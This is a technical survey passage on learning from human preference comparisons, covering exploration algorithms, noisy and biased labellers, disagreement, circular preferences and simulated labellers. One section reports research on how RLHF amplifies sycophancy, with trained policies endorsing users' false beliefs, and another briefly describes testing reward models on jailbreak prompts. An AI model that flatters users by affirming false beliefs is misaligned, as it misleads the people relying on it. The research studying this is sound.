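Suppose the reference policy's responses are worth 0, the current policy's are worth 9, and better ones worth 10 exist. If people compare each of the last two kinds with the reference policy's responses, the current policy's responses lose about once in 8,100 comparisons and the better ones about once in 22,000. The difference between these rates reaches two standard errors after about 110,000 comparisons of each kind. If people instead compare the better responses directly with the current policy's, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 19 comparisons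 are enough.

This is why the factor $1/\kappa$ appears, and it grows exponentially with the range of possible scores. Long trajectories make it larger because a sum over many steps can cover a wide range. With 20 steps, each worth up to 1, $1/\kappa$ is about 485 million. Feng and Fu state that the corresponding constant in their bound is 2 for the logistic function, but this must be a mistake. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 0.25, so the constant is at least 4, and for score gaps of up to $H$ it is about $e^H$.

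Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove the exponential factor for single responses to prompts. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, gives a bonus to policies that might have a high probability of beating an opponent, instead of policies that might have a high reward. It also improves the opponent during training. A fixed policy generates the second response in each pair for one interval, and then the policy learned in that interval replaces it.

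In the proof, if the opponent is much worse than the best policy, a policy that reliably beats it has a reward higher by at least a constant amount, even though the comparisons can't show how much higher. The new policy then becomes the opponent for the next interval. After about $R$ intervals, where $R$ is the range of rewards, the opponent is good enough for its comparisons to be informative. Chen, Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward is at most 1 higher than its opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in the probability of winning, which replaces the exponential factor with a linear one.

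To get within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, SE-POPO needs a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{d\,R^7\log N}{\epsilon^2}.$$

This is a theoretical advance, because earlier researchers had suspected that the exponential dependence was unavoidable. But ignoring constants, $R^7$ exceeds $e^R$ until $R$ is about 22, where the worse response would win less than once in a billion comparisons. For realistic ranges, the idea of an improving opponent is more useful than the bound. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix extends it to more general classes. It also requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$. With 10,000 comparisons, $\beta$ must be well below 0.01, where the greedy bound would contain a factor of more than $10^{43}$.

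The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three rounds of training and a reward model as the labeller. On new prompts judged by the same reward model, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier method with a reward-based bonus and 72.4% for iterated DPO without a bonus. On AlpacaEval 2, where a different model judges, the length-adjusted win rates were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%, in the same order. Exploration helped in these runs, but by much less than the difference between the bounds might suggest.

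A separate test supports the argument about opponents. Chen, Chen and colleagues ran iterated DPO with either two responses from the current policy or one from each of the current and reference policies. Between the second and third rounds, the average reward rose from $-3.35$ to $-0.02$ with two current responses, but only from $-4.09$ to $-2.63$ when one came from the reference policy. (Their table swaps the two final figures, but their discussion and main results support the order given here.) The win rates against the starting model were much closer, at 91.2% and 89.4%, as expected where the logistic curve flattens.

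### Using the record of past comparisons

Exploration bonuses like SE-POPO's depend on the responses the policies currently generate. If a few unlucky comparisons make a kind of response look bad, the policy soon stops generating it, and the mistake can last for many rounds. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of which kinds of pairs people have already compared.

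Their method, DEPO, describes each response by the average of a frozen language model's last-layer activations, compressed to a shorter list of numbers. The uncertainty about a pair, $b$, has the same form as in *Dueling RL*, with these descriptions as the features. DEPO adds it to the policy's implied reward inside the exploration bonus. In the practical version, the bonus for a stored response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

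$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + b\right).$$

The slope of this function determines how strongly training pushes the response's probability back up. If the policy has made a response so unlikely that the first term is $-3$, the slope is 0.05 without $b$ and 0.20 with $b=2$, which makes the push four times as strong. For a response whose probability hasn't changed, the same $b$ lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.10. The bonus therefore mainly helps restore the probability of uncertain responses that the policy has made very unlikely.

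The regret bound for DEPO adapts to how well the collected comparisons cover the space of features, so it can be tighter than a worst-case bound. The bound requires the reward to be linear in those features, and the pairs the policies produce to cover every direction to at least some minimum degree. The second assumption weakens the case for the bonus, because a learner whose pairs always cover every direction will learn the reward without exploring on purpose. The practical version also rescales $b$ to keep its typical size constant during training, whereas in theory it should shrink as comparisons accumulate. Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that DEPO outperformed several strong methods on language-model benchmarks, which is better evidence for the practical method than the theorem is.

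### Do the theorems cover real neural networks?

None of these results gives a useful guarantee for a neural reward model of the size developers use. *Dueling RL* and the analysis of pessimism assume fixed features, so they apply at most to a network in which only the last layer is trained. PROSTO's kernel models include some that behave like extremely wide networks, but this has the same limitation as the proofs for Neural Dueling Bandits.

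The theorems for general function classes, such as those for PbOP and greedy sampling, formally allow neural networks. But a reward model with a billion 16-bit weights can represent up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ functions, so $\log N$ in the greedy bound is about 11 billion. Regret can't exceed 2 per comparison, so even if every other factor were 1, the bound would be uninformative for the first five billion comparisons. The eluder dimension can also be enormous, because a network can represent a function that is zero except in one small region of its inputs, and comparisons outside that region can't rule the function out. The number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of input features.

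These theorems also assume that the learner finds the best-fitting reward function and the exact best policy for it, but gradient descent guarantees neither. SE-POPO and DEPO are the only algorithms here designed to train full-sized language models, and they use approximate optimisation, which their proofs do not cover.

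## What happens when people's comparisons do not come from a single reward?

Nearly every method so far assumes that all the answers come from one reward and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real answers can break these assumptions in four ways. A labeller may press the wrong key. Most labellers may share a taste that the developer doesn't want, such as a liking for long answers. Different labellers may want different things. And preferences may be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Collecting more comparisons mostly fixes the first problem, but it only makes the other three easier to measure.

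### Careless errors

Suppose a labeller accidentally gives the opposite answer in a fraction $\epsilon$ of comparisons. If people would prefer A with probability $P$ when they make no slips, the recorded answers favour A with probability

$$(1-2\epsilon)P + \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon=10\%$, a 95% preference becomes 86% and a 62% preference becomes 60%. The better behaviour still wins more often, so enough comparisons will reveal the right order, though near-ties need about 1.6 times as many. More comparisons won't correct the spacing of the rewards. The larger reward gap shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8, while the smaller one shrinks only from 0.5 to 0.4. The 2017 system corrects for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, provided that rate is right.

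*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a related result for people who misjudge how good each behaviour is. If the misjudgements follow the same distribution for every behaviour, unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs give the correct ranking of the behaviours.

The order can be wrong, however, when some behaviours are harder to judge than others. Suppose A is the best of three ways for a robot to grip a cup, but its advantage is subtle, so people prefer it to B and to C only 55% of the time. B is obviously better than C and wins 90% of those comparisons. If every pair comes up equally often, A wins 55% of its comparisons overall and B wins 67.5%. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks behaviours by overall win rate, so the reward model puts B first, although most people prefer A to B.

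### Biases that labellers share

Comparisons that share a bias can still fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If everyone adds half a point to an answer for agreeing with the user, the fitted reward will include that half point, and collecting more comparisons will make its estimate more precise without removing it.

Training then enlarges the effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study responses that endorse a false belief in the user's prompt. Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that do this. Under the best policy for a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the share changes by

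$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}})}{Z},$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over responses that endorse the belief, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the average over the others, and $Z$ is the average over all responses.

Suppose the reference policy endorses the user's belief 30% of the time, and these responses all score 0.5 higher than the ones that correct the user. Labellers then prefer agreement in 62% of comparisons, a mild bias. The trained policy endorses the belief 41% of the time with $\beta=1$, 76% with $\beta=0.25$ and 98% with $\beta=0.1$.

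Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect practically disappears when the reference policy is confident enough to ignore the user's opinion, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. This is true only if the penalty is fairly strong. With $p=1\%$ and the same reward gap, the share rises to only 1.6% when $\beta=1$, but to 60% when $\beta=0.1$.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of agreeing responses that is just large enough to stop their share from rising, which is 0.5 in the example. This keeps the policy as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce, but the share stays at the reference policy's 30%. The method also requires a way to detect agreement. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and the direction of the gap predicted how the policy's behaviour changed.

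Labellers' beliefs about an agent's abilities can also bias their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that these beliefs significantly affected which behaviour people preferred. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy may want it to keep well away from a staircase, while someone who thinks it is agile may prefer the shorter path along the edge. These beliefs will probably change as the policy improves over several rounds. Simple interventions influenced people's beliefs in the study, so telling labellers what the current policy can do may help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about shifts in labellers' own state, which a reward model can also learn and policy training can amplify.

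### What a reward means when labellers disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth $-1$ to 80% of users and $+10$ to the other 20%, which averages to $+1.2$. If each user picks the answer they like better, 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is 1.4 lower than for leaving it out.

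No method can fix this from the choices alone. If the grant were worth only $+2$ to the poorer students, mentioning it would be harmful on average, yet every user would make the same choices. The paper proves that, in general, even unlimited comparisons of this kind aren't enough to determine which option has the higher average value.

The pooled reward represents popularity. With randomly drawn pairs, it ranks behaviours by their *Borda count*, the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers a behaviour to a randomly chosen alternative. Borda counts come from voting theory, where they are known to be vulnerable to strategic voting. A labeller who wants A to win can vote against B, A's strongest rival, even in comparisons where B is clearly better.

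When training runs over many rounds, the pairs people compare depend on the policy and the rule for choosing queries, so a behaviour's score also depends on what it was compared with. Suppose that in the first round, labellers prefer medium-length answers to short ones at three to one. In the second round, the policy writes only medium and long answers, and a new group of labellers prefers the long ones at three to one. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds and predicts that people prefer long answers to short ones at nine to one. But neither group compared long answers with short ones, and the first group might have strongly disliked the long answers.

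One partial remedy is to learn how much people's valuations vary. In *distributional preference learning*, the reward model gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the predicted probability that people prefer A to B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike the disagreement between members of an ensemble, this spread need not shrink as comparisons accumulate. A second version predicts a probability for each of several possible scores.

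Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's public comparisons. People had judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the reward model wasn't given the standard used for each pair. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts when trained on the helpfulness data, 4% when trained on the harmlessness data and 25% when trained on both. The second version of distributional learning reduced the 25% to 13% by ranking responses by a very pessimistic estimate, the lowest 1% of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The experiment did not train a chatbot on these reward models.

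### Preferences that run in circles

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, and compare all three pairs equally often. Each response then wins half of its comparisons. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, each response's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, and equal rewards achieve this. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct it. The problem is hard to detect from the loss, which is 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.673 for a model that predicts the true probabilities.

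Pooled comparisons can form a circle even when no labeller has circular preferences. Suppose 20% of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, another 20% rank them B, C, A, another 20% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 40% answer at random. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, and so do half of the random answers, which makes 60% overall. B is preferred to C, and C to A, by the same margin. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers this kind of explanation for circular choices by language models, which may mix several consistent rankings.

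With a circle, it is no longer obvious which response is best. Voting theory and game theory supply three definitions:

- A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option, meaning that people prefer it in more than half of comparisons with each one.
- A *Borda winner* has the highest average probability of winning.
- A *von Neumann winner* is a policy, possibly a random one, that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

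The table applies them to the circle and to the robot whose best grip is hard to judge.

| | The circle | The robot's grip |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | None | A |
| Borda winner | A, B and C tie | B |
| Von Neumann winner | A, B and C, a third of the time each | A every time |

A policy that always writes A loses to C 60% of the time. A policy that picks each of the three responses a third of the time wins half of its comparisons with each of them, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time. Such a policy is a von Neumann winner, which always exists when the number of options is finite and is the same as the Condorcet winner if there is one. Much of the theory of dueling bandits assumes a Condorcet winner. For example, Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a common form of regret that measures how often the best arm would beat the two that the learner picked, but there is no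 best arm when preferences form a cycle.

### Training a policy that no opponent can beat

To find a von Neumann winner, a developer can replace the reward model with a general preference model. This network takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that people prefer the first, so it can assign 60% to all three pairs in the circle.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained a general preference model and a Bradley-Terry model from the same starting networks on the same comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the general model was 94.8% accurate on a benchmark's reasoning pairs, compared with 87.8% for the Bradley-Terry model. Their accuracies were within two points of each other on the other three categories. Circular preferences probably don't explain the gain, because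 a correct solution should beat an incorrect one regardless of the other options. A more likely reason is that mistakes are easier to spot when both solutions are visible.

Policy training then becomes a game between two policies. With $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, the first policy tries to increase

$$J(\pi,\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

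and the second tries to decrease it. At the solution both players use the same policy, and neither can do better by changing. If $\beta$ is small, this policy is close to a von Neumann winner.

In the simplest form of training, the policy plays against itself. Suppose it writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Against a response drawn from this policy, A wins 51% of the time, B 47% and C 52%. Training makes C more likely and B less likely. But B beats C, so B wins more often as C becomes more common. Without a KL penalty, the policy can keep cycling among the three responses instead of settling at a third each. Averaging the policies from all the steps fixes this. A KL penalty can also make training settle, at a compromise between the equal mix and the reference policy.

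Ye and colleagues prove guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset and for learning from new comparisons collected during training. The fixed-dataset guarantees depend on how well the data cover the final policy's behaviour, and they doubt that real data ever cover it well enough. Even two models from the same family, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, were 456 nats apart on average. This is another reason to collect comparisons in rounds, where one player generates responses meant to help the other learn.

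### The case for keeping a single score

One argument for the ordinary reward model is that it needs fewer evaluations. Scoring 16 responses takes 16 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120. A score is also easier to check for faults, combine with other signals such as test results, and use with standard algorithms.

They can also argue that a circle does limited damage. In the 60% example, the reward model gives all three responses the same reward, so the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy. If that policy writes A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, its strongest opponent beats it in only 52% of comparisons. The damage is greater if the reward model wrongly gives one response a higher reward, because a policy that always writes that response loses to one of the others 60% of the time.

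The dispute depends mainly on how common circles are, and nobody seems to have measured this in the comparisons that developers collect. Most datasets cannot show a circle because they contain only one pair for each prompt. To test its model on circles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed them from ratings of the same responses on different qualities. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty. The four resulting datasets contain 216 to 363 cases each, but no judge actually made these choices.

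*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) argues that circles should be common. If at least three labellers rank the responses at random, the probability of a circle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The paper extends this to some populations in which certain responses are more popular than others. But with three labellers and three responses, random rankings produce a circle just 5.6% of the time. A long list of responses may also contain a circle among the mediocre ones while everyone agrees on the best.

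A scalar reward therefore seems a reasonable default when people broadly agree. When they disagree, users may not want a von Neumann winner either. If three groups with different tastes produce a cycle of preferences, finding out which group each person belongs to satisfies people more than giving everyone a random response.

### Simulated labellers who make mistakes

Most experiments in robot control use a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, designed a benchmark with less perfect programs. Their simulated teacher prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ with probability

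$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\big(r^A_t-r^B_t\big)\right),$$

where $r^A_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $A$, $H$ is the clip's length, and $\beta$ again measures the labeller's consistency. The factor $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 50-step clips, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight. The benchmark compares a perfect teacher with five others, each of which has one departure from perfection:

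- One answers at random according to the formula, with $\beta=1$.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- One skips a query if neither clip shows much good behaviour.
- One calls a tie if the two clips are nearly equal.
- One is short-sighted, with $\gamma=0.9$.

The team tested *PEBBLE* and a version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. *PEBBLE* did better in most cases, so its lead did not depend on perfect labels. But both methods often did badly with the two teachers who could give wrong answers. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model towards less certain answers, did not help. On the four-legged robot, ties and skipped queries gave better results than perfect answers. When two clips are nearly equal, a tie trains the reward model to rate them about the same, whereas a forced choice trains it to rate one higher.

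Other rankings of methods are less stable. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tested methods with up to 20% of labels wrong. When errors were rare, some earlier methods got higher returns than the paper's method on particular datasets, but their returns fell by as much as 73% as errors increased. The paper's method scores behaviour by its similarity to all the preferred clips together, and its returns stayed about the same. The best method for a perfect labeller may therefore be a poor choice for people, who disagree with each other about 25% of the time, according to studies the paper cites.

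*B-Pref* also leaves out most of the problems above. Its teachers all answer according to one fixed reward, which is also used to evaluate the policy. Their only shared bias is giving more weight to the end of a clip. They never disagree about the goal or change their standards between rounds.

### A crowd compared with a program

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, 2024) tested how well a program that labels without error can replace human labellers. They taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The reward model trained on 100 of these pairs per round. The table shows the robot's performance as a fraction of what it achieved with the benchmark's own reward, averaged over ten runs.

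| Task | After one round, crowd | After one round, program | After the last round, crowd | After the last round, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The crowd's labels were better than the program's in the first round, when both labelled the same clips. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. Early clips show a robot moving aimlessly, and people often called them equal, while the program always recorded a clear preference based on a tiny difference.

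Performance with the two kinds of labels then stayed similar until comparisons stopped, at step 190,000 of 500,000. The reward models were frozen from that point, and performance was worse with the ones trained on the crowd's labels. The paper attributes this to people struggling to tell good clips apart once the robot's behaviour is close to the target. That explanation fits the near-ties in developers' late batches, but not the crowd's growing agreement, which rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

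Some of the gap may instead come from how the study measured success. The program's labels came from the same hand-written reward that graded the robot, while people used their own idea of walking. The robot trained to walk on the crowd's labels ran, with both feet off the ground at times, so people may have been rewarding something the benchmark does not. A low benchmark score therefore doesn't show that people would have disliked the result.

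Using only the pairs on which people agreed most did not reliably help. In a first-round test, the walking robot reached 0.56 with the 100 pairs with the highest agreement and 0.87 with 100 random pairs. For running, the high-agreement pairs did slightly better, reaching 1.08 compared with 1.01 for random pairs. Like Meta's filtering for Llama 3, this selection discards informative near-ties.

Simulation therefore seems good enough for comparing early versions of a method, but it probably overstates how well the final policy will satisfy people. Even this crowd gave more reliable labels than most developers can afford. If each person independently gives the right answer 60% of the time, the majority of 50 people is right more than 90% of the time, whereas a project that collects one label per pair gets the right answer only 60% of the time.

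### A few reward models instead of one

If labellers fall into groups, a developer can fit a reward model to each group. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose this for devices such as powered exoskeletons, where regulation makes it expensive to validate a separate policy for each user. Their method, PREC, works in three steps:

1. Train the lower layers of a network to predict how the robot's state will change, using everyone's recordings but no labels.
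2. Place each user in the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels, retrain each group's reward model, and repeat.
3. Train one policy for each group.

In the second step, each group's training also includes users outside the group, with a small weight. Otherwise, a group with only two or three users could overfit their labels, and the next pass could then assign the wrong users to it.

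The experiments used 30 simulated users and four simulated robots. Users differed in how much they cared about three qualities, such as stability and energy use, and each labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. With three or five groups, PREC produced higher satisfaction than a single pooled reward model or a separate model for each user, both on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely persisted when the team altered 16% or 28% of the labels, using the kinds of error from *B-Pref*.

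A pooled model has plenty of labels but averages conflicting tastes, while an individual model fits one person's taste but learns from only 50 labels. Grouping users is a compromise, so its advantage over individual models should shrink as each user provides more labels. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested PREC with real people, whose tastes may not divide into a few groups and may change after the system assigns them to one. The experiments also used ratings of single clips, so they don't show how well the method would group people from pairwise comparisons.

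### Asking for reasons as well as choices

Two labellers may prefer the same path for a robot, one because it is short and the other because it is safe. Their votes are identical, but they would disagree about a short but dangerous path. Asking them for their reasons could reveal the difference.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of paths that a simulated robot drove around obstacles. For each preferred path, the labeller ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The team trained policies on the environment's reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three people compared the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced them.

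| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Chosen by raters, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen by raters, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78% | 67% | 73% | 80% |

Reasons helped a lot compared with choices alone. But regularisation, which here penalises rewards that are large or that jump from one step to the next, helped at least as much and required nothing extra from labellers. With regularisation in place, adding reasons made almost no difference to the raters' judgments and had mixed effects on success. With so few comparisons, the reasons may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting, which regularisation also does.

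The method also makes limited use of reasons. A tick for "smoothness" explains why the winner won, but it doesn't show whether the loser was safer, and the reward model combines everything into one score. Torne and colleagues' freeform preferences avoid both problems by keeping a separate comparison and score for each quality.
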